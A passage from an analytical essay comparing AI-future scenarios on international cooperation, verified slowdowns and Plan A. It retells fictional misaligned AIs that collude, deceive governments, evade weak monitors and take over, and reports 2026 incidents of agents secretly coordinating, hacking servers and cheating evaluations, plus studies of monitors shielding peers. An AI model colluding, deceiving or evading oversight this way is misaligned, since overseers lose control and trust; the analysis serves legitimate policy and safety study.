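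Cooperation can also come too late. In "Decentralised Mayhem", the United States, the EU and China pass matching laws against publishing the most powerful models, but only after a research collective has broken the safeguards on one that anyone can download. The laws can't remove the copies already in circulation.

The two worst endings in the study involve no working agreement between governments. "Hot War" begins after China offers a pause on military AI and the United States refuses it because it couldn't verify China's compliance. In "Loss of Control", a race produces many misaligned AI systems with conflicting goals. These systems reach a fatal agreement with one another and build a common successor, and by 2196 only 220 million people remain, all confined to protected zones.

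### Scores for cooperation and security

The Government Office for Science makes it possible to compare cooperation with safety directly, because it scores both. Its security score covers whether AI systems act as intended and stay under human control, and how much harm malicious users do. The scenarios score as follows:

| Scenario | Cooperation | Security |
|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 3 | 4 |
| Open Frontier | 2 | 2 |
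| Augmented Growth | 5 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 1 | 4 |
| Take-Off | 1 | 1 |

The two scores tend to rise together, with a correlation of about 0.69, which drops to 0.41 without "Augmented Growth". These correlations show what the writers and the experts they consulted thought belonged together, but five invented futures can't show how cooperation affects safety in the real world.

"Transformation Economy" is an exception. Nations hardly cooperate on AI, yet systems generally do what their operators want because technical research has gone well. The danger is economic. Two American companies dominate the market, unemployment reaches recession levels, and most of the profits go outside Britain.

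No scenario in the set combines close cooperation with dangerous AI systems. The Government Office for Science added its one strongly cooperative scenario, "Augmented Growth", in the 2026 edition to give a more balanced picture of risks and opportunities, so the scenario was included partly because it is positive.

Even that future involves only modest cooperation. A score of 5 means countries agree on shared standards while strategic competition and military use of AI continue. In "Augmented Growth", dangerous incidents lead the EU and the Five Eyes countries (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States) to adopt common safety rules. Other countries comply only partly, and some may be evading the rules. The office also warns that dangerous systems could still spread after 2030. The United States and China do not slow AI down together or build it jointly in any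 of its scenarios.

The gap matters because the office encourages officials to test their policies against all five futures. An official testing a proposed AI treaty would find several futures without much cooperation and one where cooperation mostly succeeds, but none where countries honour the treaty and still lose control of their AI.

### Cooperation as a remedy

Cass-Beggs and da Mota recommend cooperation as a response to the dangers in their scenarios, but don't use it to distinguish the scenarios from one another. The dangers include war between two powers with superintelligence, tyranny by a single power, and a superintelligence that nobody controls. In the last scenario, cautious companies build safe systems but lose the race to reckless competitors.

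They list a case in which several governments jointly control one superintelligence through an international organisation, but they don't write a story for it. In a note, they argue that joint control might guard against tyranny, since the military powers in the organisation could threaten to retaliate if one of them tried to take over. They add that the organisation would need protection against capture by a small international faction, a danger that none of their narratives explores.

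In another note, Cass-Beggs and da Mota imagine a worldwide ban on AI that matches or exceeds human ability. They think such a world could be highly prosperous and much less precarious than one where progress had stalled by itself, though the ban would be hard to maintain. They reach this favourable judgement of a cooperative future in a few lines, without following the ban through the decades it might have to last.

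### MIRI's four scenarios

MIRI's team openly favours cooperation. In its preferred scenario, countries build an "off switch", meaning the technical, legal and institutional means to stop dangerous AI work anywhere. They later use it to impose a halt that might last decades.

In the second scenario, the US National Project, the American government races to build superintelligence and use it to control AI development worldwide. Under Light-Touch, private companies carry on much as they do now. Threat of Sabotage is a stand-off in which countries hold back because rivals would attack any project that got too far ahead. AI slows down in that world too, but through fear and not by agreement. The team rates four risks for each scenario:

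| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Bad lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Mid |
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | High | High | Mid | Mid |
| Threat of Sabotage | Mid | Low | High | Mid |

The halt rates at least as well as every other scenario on every risk, which fits the idea that cooperation is safer. But it rates no better than carrying on as now for bad lock-in, which includes a stable global dictatorship. The team accepts that someone could abuse an off switch for authoritarian ends. It expects careful design and joint enforcement to reduce that risk, and considers a coordinated halt less likely to produce a dictatorship than a halt imposed by one victorious country.

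These ratings are the team's own judgements, based mainly on how it describes each scenario. A halt that works as described almost has to score low on loss of control, because nobody is building the systems that people might lose control of. The outcome after the halt is harder to judge, because MIRI's team mostly leaves that question to the future. It calls the halt "not a complete strategy" and mentions a single scientific project like CERN as one possible next step, but its cooperative scenario doesn't describe an ending.

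### Table-top exercises

A scenario's writer decides everything that happens in it, but players in a table-top exercise can surprise the organisers. These exercises are role-playing games in which people act as governments, companies or AI systems in an unfolding crisis. Intelligence Rising is one of the best-documented examples. According to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025), it usually has four teams, which play governments such as the United States and China and companies such as OpenAI and DeepSeek. A full game takes four to five hours.

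*Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) draws on 43 games played over four years, almost 200 hours in total. In these games, races destabilised the simulated world and players often turned to international agreements. Doubts about whether the agreements would hold also recurred. The facilitators concluded that international cooperation is crucial for reducing catastrophic risk.

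This is better evidence than a single author's story, because many players sought agreements without a script. But the findings come from facilitators reflecting on games they ran themselves, and the game is meant to let people experience an AI race, so players naturally see cooperation as the way out of trouble. A short game also favours treaties, because players who sign one in the fourth hour may go home feeling that they have saved the world, without playing through the next 20 years, when inspectors could gain power or the agreed tests could miss something.

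The AI Futures Project runs its own exercises. About 25 of them informed *AI 2027*, along with comments from more than 100 people. We can judge from the number of exercises how much practice the writers had at thinking through such crises, but not how often the players reached an agreement or what happened when they did.

A player's skill or mood can also change the outcome. After one AI exercise, a participant thought the China team had been too timid and might have done better by pushing for a deal early. With a bolder player, the same game might have produced a treaty. Forty games with similar players would repeat the effects of their temperament and shared beliefs, so they would provide less evidence than forty independent observations.

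### What a story can and cannot establish

Scenarios and games can show which paths people find plausible, and they sometimes reveal a problem that a general argument would miss, but they can't show how likely those paths are. The Government Office for Science leaves estimates of likelihood out of its work. The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* explains that the think tank chose its scenarios partly because they were varied and thought-provoking. If four of its ten endings feature cooperation, that reflects what the think tank wanted readers to consider, not a 40% chance of cooperation.

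Adding detail to a scenario makes it more convincing but less probable. If a scenario requires eight events in sequence, and each has an 80% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the chance that all eight happen is about 17%. This applies whether the treaty in the scenario prevents a catastrophe or causes one.

Writers also choose their endings, even when they try to let events lead them. *AI 2027* says it was not written to reach any particular conclusion, but after finishing the first ending, its team added a second to show a more hopeful outcome. In its January 2026 successor, the AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, rival AI systems strike a deal. The successor's author is more optimistic about alignment than most of the group and has said that the story reflects this. A more pessimistic colleague could have kept the deal and written a different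 outcome.

Stories about cooperation also tend to change several things at once. At least one exercise began with an American administration much more competent and much more worried about AI than the participant who described the exercise expected a real one to be. That administration then led an international agreement to pause. If such a game goes well, the treaty may be the reason, but a government that capable might also have handled a race better than most.

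To separate the effects of cooperation and competence, writers would need at least four stories, in which a competent government cooperates or races and an incompetent one does the same. Comparing the competent government's two futures would suggest what cooperation adds, and comparing the two cooperative futures would suggest how much depends on competence. These comparisons would still only show what the writers believe, but they would make those beliefs easier to examine.

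The two endings of "Diplomacy" come close to such a comparison. They begin with the same governments and the same bargain, and first differ in whether alignment research succeeds. In "Licensed Utopia", the lie detector arrives before the treaty and makes it workable. Özcan and colleagues thus give technical progress much of the credit for their best cooperative future, although the agreement helped fund the research.

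"Unstable Pause" is also useful because people can check one of its mechanisms, a release ban that cuts off outside researchers, without believing the rest of the story. Negotiators who want such a ban could ask which universities and safety institutes would keep access to unreleased models, and on what terms.

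## How could rivals agree to install a misaligned system?

The race ending of *AI 2027* is a rare published story in which rivals keep an agreement built around a misaligned AI system. The branch is named for a decision to keep racing, but it ends with a treaty between the United States and China. Under the treaty, both countries install the same new AI system, which kills nearly everyone.

### The 2029 deal

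In October 2027, researchers at OpenBrain, a fictional American company, suspect that their best system, Agent-4, is working against them, but a committee of company leaders and officials votes 6–4 to keep using it. Agent-4 then designs its successor, Agent-5, with the sole goal of making the world safe for Agent-4. OpenBrain uses older models to monitor Agent-5, but Agent-2 and Agent-3 are too weak to follow what it does, and Agent-4 is on its side.

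By then, China has fallen three months behind, and its leader offers unprecedented concessions in exchange for a pause. OpenBrain's leaders argue that the president shouldn't stop while the United States is winning, and he lets the race continue. By the end of the year, Agent-5 is advising cabinet officials, military leaders and powerful members of Congress.

The leading Chinese system, DeepCent-2, is misaligned too. In early 2028 it recognises that Agent-5 is doing what DeepCent-2 would do given the chance. The two systems have different goals, but they secretly agree to support each other's interests against humans. Agent-5 then persuades American generals that China is building terrifying new weapons, while the Chinese systems make the same argument about America in Beijing. Both countries give AI a larger role in their armed forces and set up special economic zones where it directs factory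 construction. By the end of 2028 these zones are producing a million robots a month.

In 2029, after long debates in which AI systems advise both governments, the United States and China agree to end the build-up. The AI systems propose the most important clause, which requires each country to replace its current system with a joint successor, Consensus-1. This successor is supposed to want America, China and everyone else to flourish. The American and Chinese systems design Consensus-1 and its hardware together. International monitors watch as the United States replaces every chip that runs Agent-5, and according to a footnote in *AI 2027*, China follows a similar procedure.

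Consensus-1 does replace the two misaligned systems, but its goals are a compromise they reached to avoid fighting each other. It waits because waiting improves its chances. Medicine advances, poverty ends, and people trust the system more each week that it does not betray them. In mid-2030, when the remaining humans have become an obstacle to its expansion, it kills almost all of them with biological weapons.

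Even so, the treaty probably did little to cause the extinction. In the scenario, humanity's last plausible chance to keep control comes in December 2027, more than a year before the deal. Without a treaty, the two AI systems would still have had their secret pact and their influence over both armies. The treaty removed the last rival to either system, but that rival had already changed sides. An agreement in late 2027, when China was asking for one, might have given people time to discover that Agent-5 was misaligned. The story therefore gives little support to racing, and more to the view that countries shouldn't sign a treaty late and on the advice of the systems it is meant to control.

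### How a treaty could become a system's goal

Daniel Kokotajlo and his co-writers think something like Consensus-1 could be useful if people knew how to align superintelligence. AI companies already write specifications, documents that describe how a model should behave, and try to train the model to follow them. The writers reason that if engineers could reliably align a superintelligence to a specification, they could align it to a treaty instead. Two rivals could then design a system that carries out a compromise between them and let it replace their existing systems.

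This arrangement would ease the fear of cheating that makes arms control so difficult. Suppose one government breaks the deal when the replacement is 30% complete in both countries. It would have to fight all of its adversary's systems, as well as the treaty-bound systems that already run 30% of its own infrastructure. If either government hid data centres that still ran its old AI, the new system would be obliged to find and expose them once it ran most of the country. Cheating would become more dangerous as the replacement went on, so neither side would have to rely on the other's goodwill.

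All of this depends on being able to put chosen goals into a superintelligence. AI 2027 says this is impossible today, and the humans in its story never learn how. Agent-4 does, and it makes Agent-5 loyal to itself. By 2029, only the governments' AI systems can decide what Consensus-1 will want, even though the governments can still write the treaty.

The same method therefore works for the AI systems' private bargain. Two misaligned systems with different goals have reason to distrust each other, since each might cooperate only until it could win alone. A successor they design together removes that worry, just as it was supposed to for the governments. The international monitors can't detect the substitution because they check whether the chips are running Consensus-1, not what Consensus-1 is trying to do.

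### Veld's three-way bargain

In January 2026 the AI Futures Project published a variation by Steven Veld in which one of the negotiating systems is aligned. Three American companies are within a month of one another in the race, and one of them, Elaris Labs, has a trustworthy system called Elara-3. OpenBrain's Agent-4 is still misaligned, but this time it prepares in case its makers shut it down.

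Agent-4 lets Chinese hackers steal a copy and joins forces with the leading Chinese system, later renamed Deep-2. The American president orders OpenBrain to shut Agent-4 down, but by then copies exist elsewhere. It soon offers itself to governments that fear American dominance, and more than a dozen countries begin to use it. In December 2027 Iran attacks an Elaris data centre in the United Arab Emirates, and Russia and China warn that further American progress in AI could justify a nuclear response.

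Agent-4 and Deep-2 put their chance of taking over the world at only 10%, and they expect to fall behind because the United States has far more compute. They propose a settlement to Elara-3. Humans would keep Earth, which the two misaligned systems care little about. Deep-2 would get 50% of the rest of the universe, Agent-4 would get 25%, and Elara-3 would look after the remaining 25% for the United States and its allies. Elara-3 reports the whole conversation to the White House, which accepts the deal. Agent-4 and Deep-2 tell their governments only about the public part, an arms control treaty.

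Enforcing the treaty is painful at first. Countries shut down about 90% of the world's AI computing power, cut the high-speed links between many of the remaining chips, and put up with stifling surveillance. Making enough new chips that can run only Consensus-1 takes most of a year. In this story, Consensus-1 enforces both the treaty and the secret division of space. The treaty prevents a world war. In the following decades, Elara-3 helps overthrow China's government and other authoritarian regimes, and countries join a world government led by the United States. People settle other galaxies, but they permanently lose three quarters of space.

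Veld's story adds less support for the mechanism than an independent story would, because he took the idea of Consensus-1 from *AI 2027*. He also tried one ending without it and another in which it protected the interests of many nations, but both ran into problems. He doesn't know whether those problems reflect something real or his own lack of imagination. He thinks the treaty could just as plausibly collapse, and he chose the version where it holds largely because it was easier to work out. Kokotajlo found the sequence of upheaval and grand treaty a little too fast and too optimistic, though he said similar things happen quite often in the group's table-top exercises.

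### Is losing three quarters of space a catastrophe?

The loss in Veld's story counts as a catastrophe because it permanently removes much of what the future could have held. How bad it is depends on how the value of the future grows with its size. For someone who thinks twice as many flourishing worlds would be twice as good, losing three quarters of them for certain is as bad as a 75% chance of losing them all. Someone who cares mainly about whether people survive and live well may see only a small loss, because a quarter of the universe is far more than humanity could use for a very long time.

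The 10% figure makes the deal look worse, because if it is right, refusing would have left humans with a 90% chance of keeping all of space. Leaving aside the damage from a war, accepting is the better choice only if a quarter of space is worth more than 90% as much as all of it. Many people might think it is, and a war would also have killed a great many. Veld explains that Agent-4 and Deep-2 can demand more than their strength justifies because Elara-3 wants to avoid a war's destruction and, like the humans it represents, would rather take a smaller share than risk everything.

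The politics of the settlement are harder to accept than the lost galaxies. Only the highest levels of the American government know that the division of space exists, so nearly everyone alive loses most of the future without being asked. Governments that signed an arms control treaty find out later that they also helped install the system that decided their future. This outcome is tolerable compared with extinction or nuclear war, but it is a catastrophe compared with a public agreement made before Agent-4 escaped, even for someone who doesn't care about distant galaxies.

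### Four conditions and the safeguards against them

In both stories, the deal depends on four conditions.

| Condition | Race ending of *AI 2027* | Veld's scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Governments cannot check the new system's goals | Agent-5 has largely designed the system that monitors it | World leaders think the treaty is much narrower than it is |
| Governments rely on AI advice | Officials almost always accept Agent-5's recommendations | Elara-3 persuades American leaders to negotiate, while Deep-2 misleads China's |
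| The AI systems can bargain with each other | Agent-5 and DeepCent-2 make a pact in 2028 | Agent-4 and Deep-2 contact Elara-3 without human monitoring |
| Replacement leaves no independent rival | Consensus-1 replaces the systems of both countries | Consensus-1 runs on most of the world's AI chips |

All four conditions hold in both stories, yet humanity dies out in one and survives in the other. The main difference is that one of the systems designing Veld's Consensus-1 was aligned with human interests. That one negotiator saved Earth, but only a quarter of space.

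The most direct safeguard is a reliable way to read an AI system's goals, which would prevent the first condition from being met. Governments could then refuse to install Consensus-1, or discover much earlier that their advisers were misaligned. In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, OpenBrain moves in this direction by returning to models whose reasoning people can follow. Veld's characters try a less complete method: Agent-4 and Elara-3 test each other under government supervision. Agent-4 hides enough evidence to make the results ambiguous, but the president still correctly concludes that it is probably misaligned, so imperfect checks can be useful if leaders are willing to act on a probability.

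Governments could avoid depending on superhuman advisers by not building them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would limit the scale of AI training and restrict dangerous research, with inspectors tracking AI chips to verify compliance. People could keep using current AI, but there would be no superintelligence to install in the final replacement. The agreement might not completely end the reliance on AI advice, however. Kokotajlo and his co-writers think their story would still work if Agent-5 were only as good at politics as a typical corporate lobbyist, and a system could reach that level without being superintelligent.

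Requiring a human to approve every decision would help less. By Bessent's account, Trump and Xi accepted a rule in Shenzhen that would keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. Such a rule might have slowed the arms build-up in *AI 2027*, but it would not have stopped the treaty, because officials negotiated and signed that themselves, relying on dishonest advice.

Governments could try to stop the AI systems from bargaining by keeping them apart and having people read everything they exchange. This is hard to do while the two systems are designing a successor together, because they have to share a lot of technical work that people may not understand. Separation may also fail if systems with similar aims can guess what the others will do. A safer rule would bar any AI system from helping to design the system that enforces a treaty on it, but people would then need to be able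 to design that system without such help.

The AI Futures Project's *Plan A* would preserve independent rivals. As Axios quoted it, the plan involves "multiple companies across multiple countries" developing AI slowly, so no single successor would replace all their systems. Rivals help only if at least one of their systems is aligned or is unwilling to join the others. Suppose three companies each have an independent 30% chance of building an aligned system. The chance that at least one succeeds is about 66%, but the chance that at least one fails is about 97%, so the world would probably have both aligned and misaligned systems. If all three use the same flawed training method, their results are no longer independent, and the extra companies add much less protection.

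### Barak's objection

The mechanism requires AI systems with different makers and different instructions to side with each other against humans. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist with ties to Harvard and OpenAI, doubts that systems like today's would do this. In *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (Barak, 2026), he argues that current models show "bounded misalignment", meaning that their failures are still related to the task they were given. They may exploit a loophole in the task or pursue it beyond common-sense limits. But they generally don't engage in what researchers call scheming, which is pretending to do one job while secretly working towards a long-term goal of their own.

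If Barak is right, a model told to do a job and another told to monitor it have no shared agenda that would lead them to collude. Either may make a mistake, but adding monitors makes it more likely that one will notice a failure. If each monitor has an independent 50% chance of catching a failure, five will catch about 97% of failures, but if all five are colluding with the model they are watching, the number of monitors doesn't matter. If Barak is right, developers could also use their strongest models as monitors. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain leaves most of the monitoring to Agent-2, which is hopelessly outclassed, and none of OpenBrain's stronger models is trustworthy.

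Barak considers *AI 2027* more realistic than stories in which AI suddenly leaps ahead, but he thinks its outcome is unlikely and expects warning signs beforehand. He points out that an OpenAI model disproved an 80-year-old geometry conjecture with reasoning whose summary alone ran to 125 pages, so models can already carry out long plans without obvious signs of scheming.

Barak does not claim that this will last. He writes that scheming might emerge as capabilities grow, and that testing for it will become harder as models get better at recognising their situation. He therefore wants developers to look for it throughout training, before a model is good enough to hide it. He also accepts that bounded misalignment could do extreme harm if AI systems take on high-stakes work, including the design of their successors.

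Those who expect scheming can accept most of Barak's description of current models, because their own account begins with the same kind of behaviour. In *AI 2027*, Agent-3 is dishonest and tries to look good, but it isn't plotting against anyone. Agent-4 starts plotting only after much more intensive training on long, difficult tasks. Both Barak and Kokotajlo would expect bounded misalignment in 2026, so it can't settle which of them is right about more powerful systems. Developers also train away the misbehaviour they can see, so a clean record may mean that they have fixed the problem or that only the hidden part remains.

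Even some strong criticism of current models describes bounded failures. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, from April 2026, mainly criticizes sloppy work and exaggerated claims of success, especially on tasks that are hard to check. A model like this could be dangerous in treaty negotiations without scheming. Deciding whether a proposed superintelligence has safe goals is among the hardest tasks to check, and an adviser that habitually overstates its success might tell both governments that the goals are safe.

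### Do AI systems side with one another?

In 2026 researchers gathered the first substantial evidence on this question, some of it from a real incident. On 21 July, after Barak's essay had appeared, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents were taking a cybersecurity test and had set up a message board without permission. Fortune's *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* (2026) reports that similar behaviour had appeared during training in May.

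Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI's offices examining the incident for *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had taken part in the attack, as reported in SC Magazine UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations*. About 95% of the attackers were copies of one internal research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

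The incident shows that large numbers of AI agents can organise themselves against their developer's rules, and that copies of two different models can join the same effort. It still fits Barak's idea of bounded misalignment fairly well, because the agents were cooperating to get good results on the work OpenAI had given them. They had concluded that some of their tasks might be impossible, and this appears to have motivated them to cheat, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). They also had the same kind of task, whereas Barak's argument is about models with different instructions.

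*Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (Potter et al., 2026) comes closer to testing his claim. In several of its scenarios, a model had to judge another AI's performance, and a poor result would lead to the other AI's shutdown. All eight models in the study sometimes protected the other AI by acting against their instructions, although nobody had told them to protect it. They did so more often when the other AI had been cooperative in the past, in some conditions up to 99% of the time. As monitors, these models were biased in favour of the AI they were supposed to judge.

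In comments published by Fortune (2026), the researchers suggested that the models might have a general aversion to harming other agents or be showing "something resembling AI solidarity". *Peer preservation in LLMs* (2026), a replication, supports the first explanation. It found the same overall pattern in five models, then replaced the AI under review with a human employee who would lose their job after a bad score. The four models in this part of the study protected the human about as much as the AI. This is evidence against a special loyalty among AI systems, but a monitor that is too lenient because it is averse to causing harm will still miss problems.

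*Colosseum* (2026) tested whether models would collude when two agents in a larger group had a private channel but no instruction to misuse it. About 58% of the models acted in ways that gave the pair some advantage over the others. However, the study counted any advantage above zero, which many models could have gained by chance. By a stricter measure, based on another model's ratings of the agents' behaviour, only about 11% colluded without prompting.

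Together, these results weaken Barak's assurance that a monitor will stick to its own instructions, but they don't show AI systems pursuing a shared long-term plan. None of the studies tests the crucial step in *AI 2027*, where systems built by rival countries, with different goals, make a bargain and keep it. Researchers could begin to test that now by giving models from different developers conflicting goals and a chance to make deals with each other against their users' interests.

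Warning signs would help only if someone acted on them. OpenBrain's researchers found signs that Agent-4 was misaligned and told the committee, which voted to continue partly because the Chinese competitor was two months behind.

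## How could a verified slowdown or halt make matters worse?

Under a verified slowdown, OpenBrain's committee could have seen that its Chinese competitor had slowed down too, and would have had more time to investigate the warning signs. Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, set out the most detailed design for such an agreement, Plan A, in *AI 2040* (July 2026). Plan A is a recommendation told as a story in which superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. *Introducing Plan A* (Alexander, 2026) calls it a wish list.

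Critics, several of them sympathetic, have pointed out ways an agreement like this could leave the world in more danger than no agreement would.

### How Plan A works

*A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* describes a scenario in which the US president who takes office in 2029 makes a deal with China, and other countries with large AI programmes join later. Each country declares where its AI chips are. For a while nobody trains new models, though people can keep using existing ones. After long negotiations, training resumes under a rule of "total research transparency", which requires companies to publish their designs, training methods and alignment techniques. They don't have to publish the finished models, because anyone could then strip out the safeguards.

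In the 80,000 Hours interview *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo explained that if companies publish their research, outsiders can spot unsafe practices and see what values a company is putting into its models. Competitors can also catch up, so no company or country builds an overwhelming lead. Under Plan A, each government regulates its own companies and can check what the others are doing, without a world regulator. The writers think this is feasible because about 99% of the computing power that matters for AI is in large data centres that countries could declare.

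AI keeps improving during the slowdown, mostly because countries keep adding chips. Companies have less reason to invest in better algorithms when they must hand them to rivals, and governments can agree to ban algorithms that look dangerous. By the mid-2030s, AI systems outperform top human experts, and the world pauses there while huge numbers of these systems work on alignment. If they don't solve it, the pause can continue indefinitely. Daily life still changes very quickly. Governments cap economic growth at one doubling a year, and by 2036–37 only 8% of Americans have jobs, while a "citizens' dividend" supports everyone else.

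If the deal collapsed, the new chips would let the race restart with far more computing power than before. Plan A addresses this with "mutually assured compute destruction", named after the nuclear doctrine of mutually assured destruction. China builds its new data centres in Canada and the United States builds its own in Mongolia, so each side's machines are within its rival's reach. If the deal ends, American and Canadian forces move to seize the Chinese data centres, and China destroys its computers there to keep the United States from getting them. The same happens in Mongolia with the roles reversed. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that the aim is to return to roughly the situation before the deal, without starting a world war.

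The writers put the chance that governments adopt something like Plan A at 5–20%. Even if they do, Kokotajlo thinks the chance of total catastrophe is about 15%, which he compares to Russian roulette. He still prefers the plan to every alternative he knows, because he thinks that in a race, people are more likely than not to lose control of AI.

### A harmful design that passes every check

The biggest worry in *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* is that a harmful AI design will get through all the safeguards. This could happen even if every country fully complied with the deal, so it is a cooperative failure in the strict sense.

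Under Plan A, a developer that wants to train or use a more powerful system must present a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system will not cause a disaster. A persuasive safety case might still be wrong because, as Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours, a misaligned system may hide its goals until it no longer needs to.

The plan for solving alignment makes such a mistake more serious. Developers first use AI systems to monitor one another. Then they try to train expert-level systems that are honest and cooperative, though nobody can yet guarantee these traits in every situation. Those systems do most of the remaining alignment research, perhaps thinking a hundred times faster than people. If they have a hidden flaw, they are also the researchers best placed to find it, and their human supervisors have to judge a large amount of work they can't fully follow.

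In the failure cases that *AI 2040* describes, though, people in authority usually explain away the available evidence before the instruments fail. Regulators defer too much to the companies they oversee. Officials want the project to succeed, so they underestimate its risks and approve a safety case. A leader decides it is time to scale up and dares other countries to stop him.

Any verification system is vulnerable to how people interpret its results. Inspectors can establish that a data centre is using more power than its owner declared, but someone has to decide whether that is an accounting error or a secret project. The threat of losing its computers may stop a government from cheating, but it does much less to stop officials from sincerely choosing the most convenient reading of an ambiguous result, particularly when the other reading could mean confronting a nuclear power. Governments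 could reduce the problem by agreeing in advance which results require a halt and who has to justify continuing, but they would need to foresee which results matter.

Plan A answers that a harmful design could also get through in a race, where it would face less scrutiny. That is a good reason to prefer the plan if the alternative is a race, but a weaker reason for confidence in the final handover, when people give superintelligent systems control because they believe they have solved alignment. Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* reports that Richard Ngo, who helped to critique the scenario before publication, would like a slower handover than the one in the story, and that the scenario's writers would too.

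### The dry tinder argument

Tom Davidson describes a different danger in Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*. An agreement that slows AI down while chips pile up will make AI advance much faster if the agreement fails. He compares Plan A to a city that stops a fire at its gates and then builds large structures out of dry wood to study and guide it, with the wood standing for computing power.

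His numbers come from the AI Futures Project, which estimates that the world's stock of computing power will grow about fivefold a year from 2030 to 2033, or roughly a hundredfold in total, and by about another hundredfold by 2040. The group also estimates that each tenfold increase in compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. The hundredfold increase by 2033 is two tenfold steps, so it would speed up the explosion about 25 times (5 × 5), and the 10,000-fold increase by 2040 is four steps, which gives about 625 times (5⁴).

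| When the deal breaks | Compute, relative to 2030 | Speed of the explosion | Length of an explosion that would have taken a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 1 | 1 | 1 year |
| 2033 | 100 | 25 times faster | About two weeks |
| 2040 | 10,000 | About 600 times faster | Less than a day |

Algorithmic discoveries also accumulate. Companies publish them and governments ban the dangerous ones, so a country that broke the deal could use years of banned discoveries almost at once. During the 2030s, more companies and countries also gain enough chips and knowledge to start an intelligence explosion. Davidson thinks this would make the pause less stable, because any government that feared a secret project elsewhere would be tempted to move first. If the deal did break, the resulting race would be faster and more dangerous than the one the deal had prevented.

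The shortest times in the table are probably too short. A commenter on *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* objected that some research steps take a fixed amount of time, however many chips are available. Suppose that 5% of a year-long explosion, about 18 days, is waiting that extra compute can't shorten. The explosion would then last about a month if the deal broke in 2033 and just under three weeks if it broke in 2040. That makes the difference between 2033 and 2040 much smaller, but three weeks is still very little time to notice a breach, agree on what it means and respond.

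How much risk a failed deal adds depends on how dangerous AI would have been without one. Davidson points out that if an intelligence explosion is already 99% likely to kill everyone, making it a hundred times faster can't add much risk. But if a shortage of compute would have prevented a rapid explosion, and the risk of extinction was only 10%, a failed deal could create a danger that wouldn't otherwise have existed.

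Suppose, using invented figures, that the risk of catastrophe is 70% without a deal, 15% if a deal holds and 90% if it breaks. A deal then reduces the overall risk if it has at least a 27% chance of holding. In a safer world, where those risks are 10%, 2% and 50%, the deal needs at least an 83% chance of holding. People who are relatively optimistic about AI should therefore demand a much more stable deal before they support one.

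People who expect no superintelligence for decades object more simply that Plan A would require huge sacrifices for nothing. Mowshowitz agrees that the plan would be a very large mistake if superintelligence were not coming before 2050. He quotes a compromise from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, who is unsure which camp is right. Buterin suggests that both camps agree now on a list of alarming events, such as unemployment above 25%, and become much more open to a slowdown if enough of them happen. Mowshowitz likes the idea but doubts that anyone would keep the agreement, since people have already ignored many supposed red lines in AI.

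### Would governments destroy the computers?

Mutually assured compute destruction is meant to deter parties from breaking the agreement and starting an intelligence explosion. It works only if the other parties can detect a breach, can destroy the offender's machines before the explosion is over, and are willing to do so. Davidson doubts all three conditions, and willingness concerns him most. If an explosion takes two weeks or less, a few days' delay in detecting the breach or destroying the machines could be too long.

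In nuclear deterrence, fear of retaliation prevents the act that everyone wants to prevent. The United States does not attack Russia because Russia would strike back. Under Plan A, the same fear could protect a country that cheats. If the United States breaks the deal, China may leave American data centres alone because it would lose its own in return.

China would also weaken itself relative to the country it was punishing. In the scenario, the United States has 35% of the world's compute in 2040 and China has 20%, an advantage of less than two to one. Both countries also keep some older chips in storage that the agreement does not put at risk. The United States owns 80% of those and China owns 8%, so the American advantage would be ten to one after the destruction.

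The economic cost would be even harder to accept. A country that broke the deal could rebuild quickly if it kept its chip factories and robots, so the other countries would have to destroy those too. By then, these factories and robots would make up most of the physical economy. Davidson recalls that Nvidia successfully lobbied the American government to remove export controls on its chips, and he expects far stronger pressure against destroying most of a country's industry.

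Destroying only part of the world's compute would do little good. By Davidson's figures, if the parties destroyed 99% of it in 2040, they would still have a hundred times as much as in 2030, enough for an intelligence explosion 25 times faster than the one the deal was meant to prevent.

Enforcement also depends on more parties when there are more than two powers. If Europe caught up, some of its data centres would be within American reach and the rest within Chinese reach, so the United States would have to trust China to do its share of the enforcement if Europe broke the deal.

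Somebody could also make the opposite mistake and destroy the computers without good reason. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, argues that exposed data centres could invite pre-emptive attack or seizure, or rapid destruction in a false alarm. Countries can put nuclear weapons in submarines, where an enemy can't easily find them, so a leader with an uncertain warning can risk waiting. Plan A deliberately puts the valuable assets in the open, which makes waiting more dangerous.

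Warnings about AI are also likely to be less clear than warnings of a missile attack. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* notes, in the discussion below the essay, that radar can detect missiles in flight and that both sides know it. The sign of a dangerous AI project may instead be that a panel of experts, who often disagree, decides something is probably wrong. A government could also end the deal for reasons unrelated to AI safety. If its economy depended less on AI chips than its rival's, it could gain an advantage by destroying everyone's chips.

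Davidson suggests that, as the stock of chips grows, governments might hand the decision to highly reliable AI systems programmed to bomb data centres when they detect a violation, without human approval. That would make the threat more believable. But the slowdown exists because nobody yet knows how to make AI systems that reliable, and automating the decision would conflict with the principle Bessent described after the Shenzhen summit, that humans should take part in military decisions. Any change that makes the threat easier to carry out also makes a mistaken attack more likely. Requiring human approval reduces that risk, but it also allows the delays and second thoughts that make the threat hard to believe.

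### Chips first or software first?

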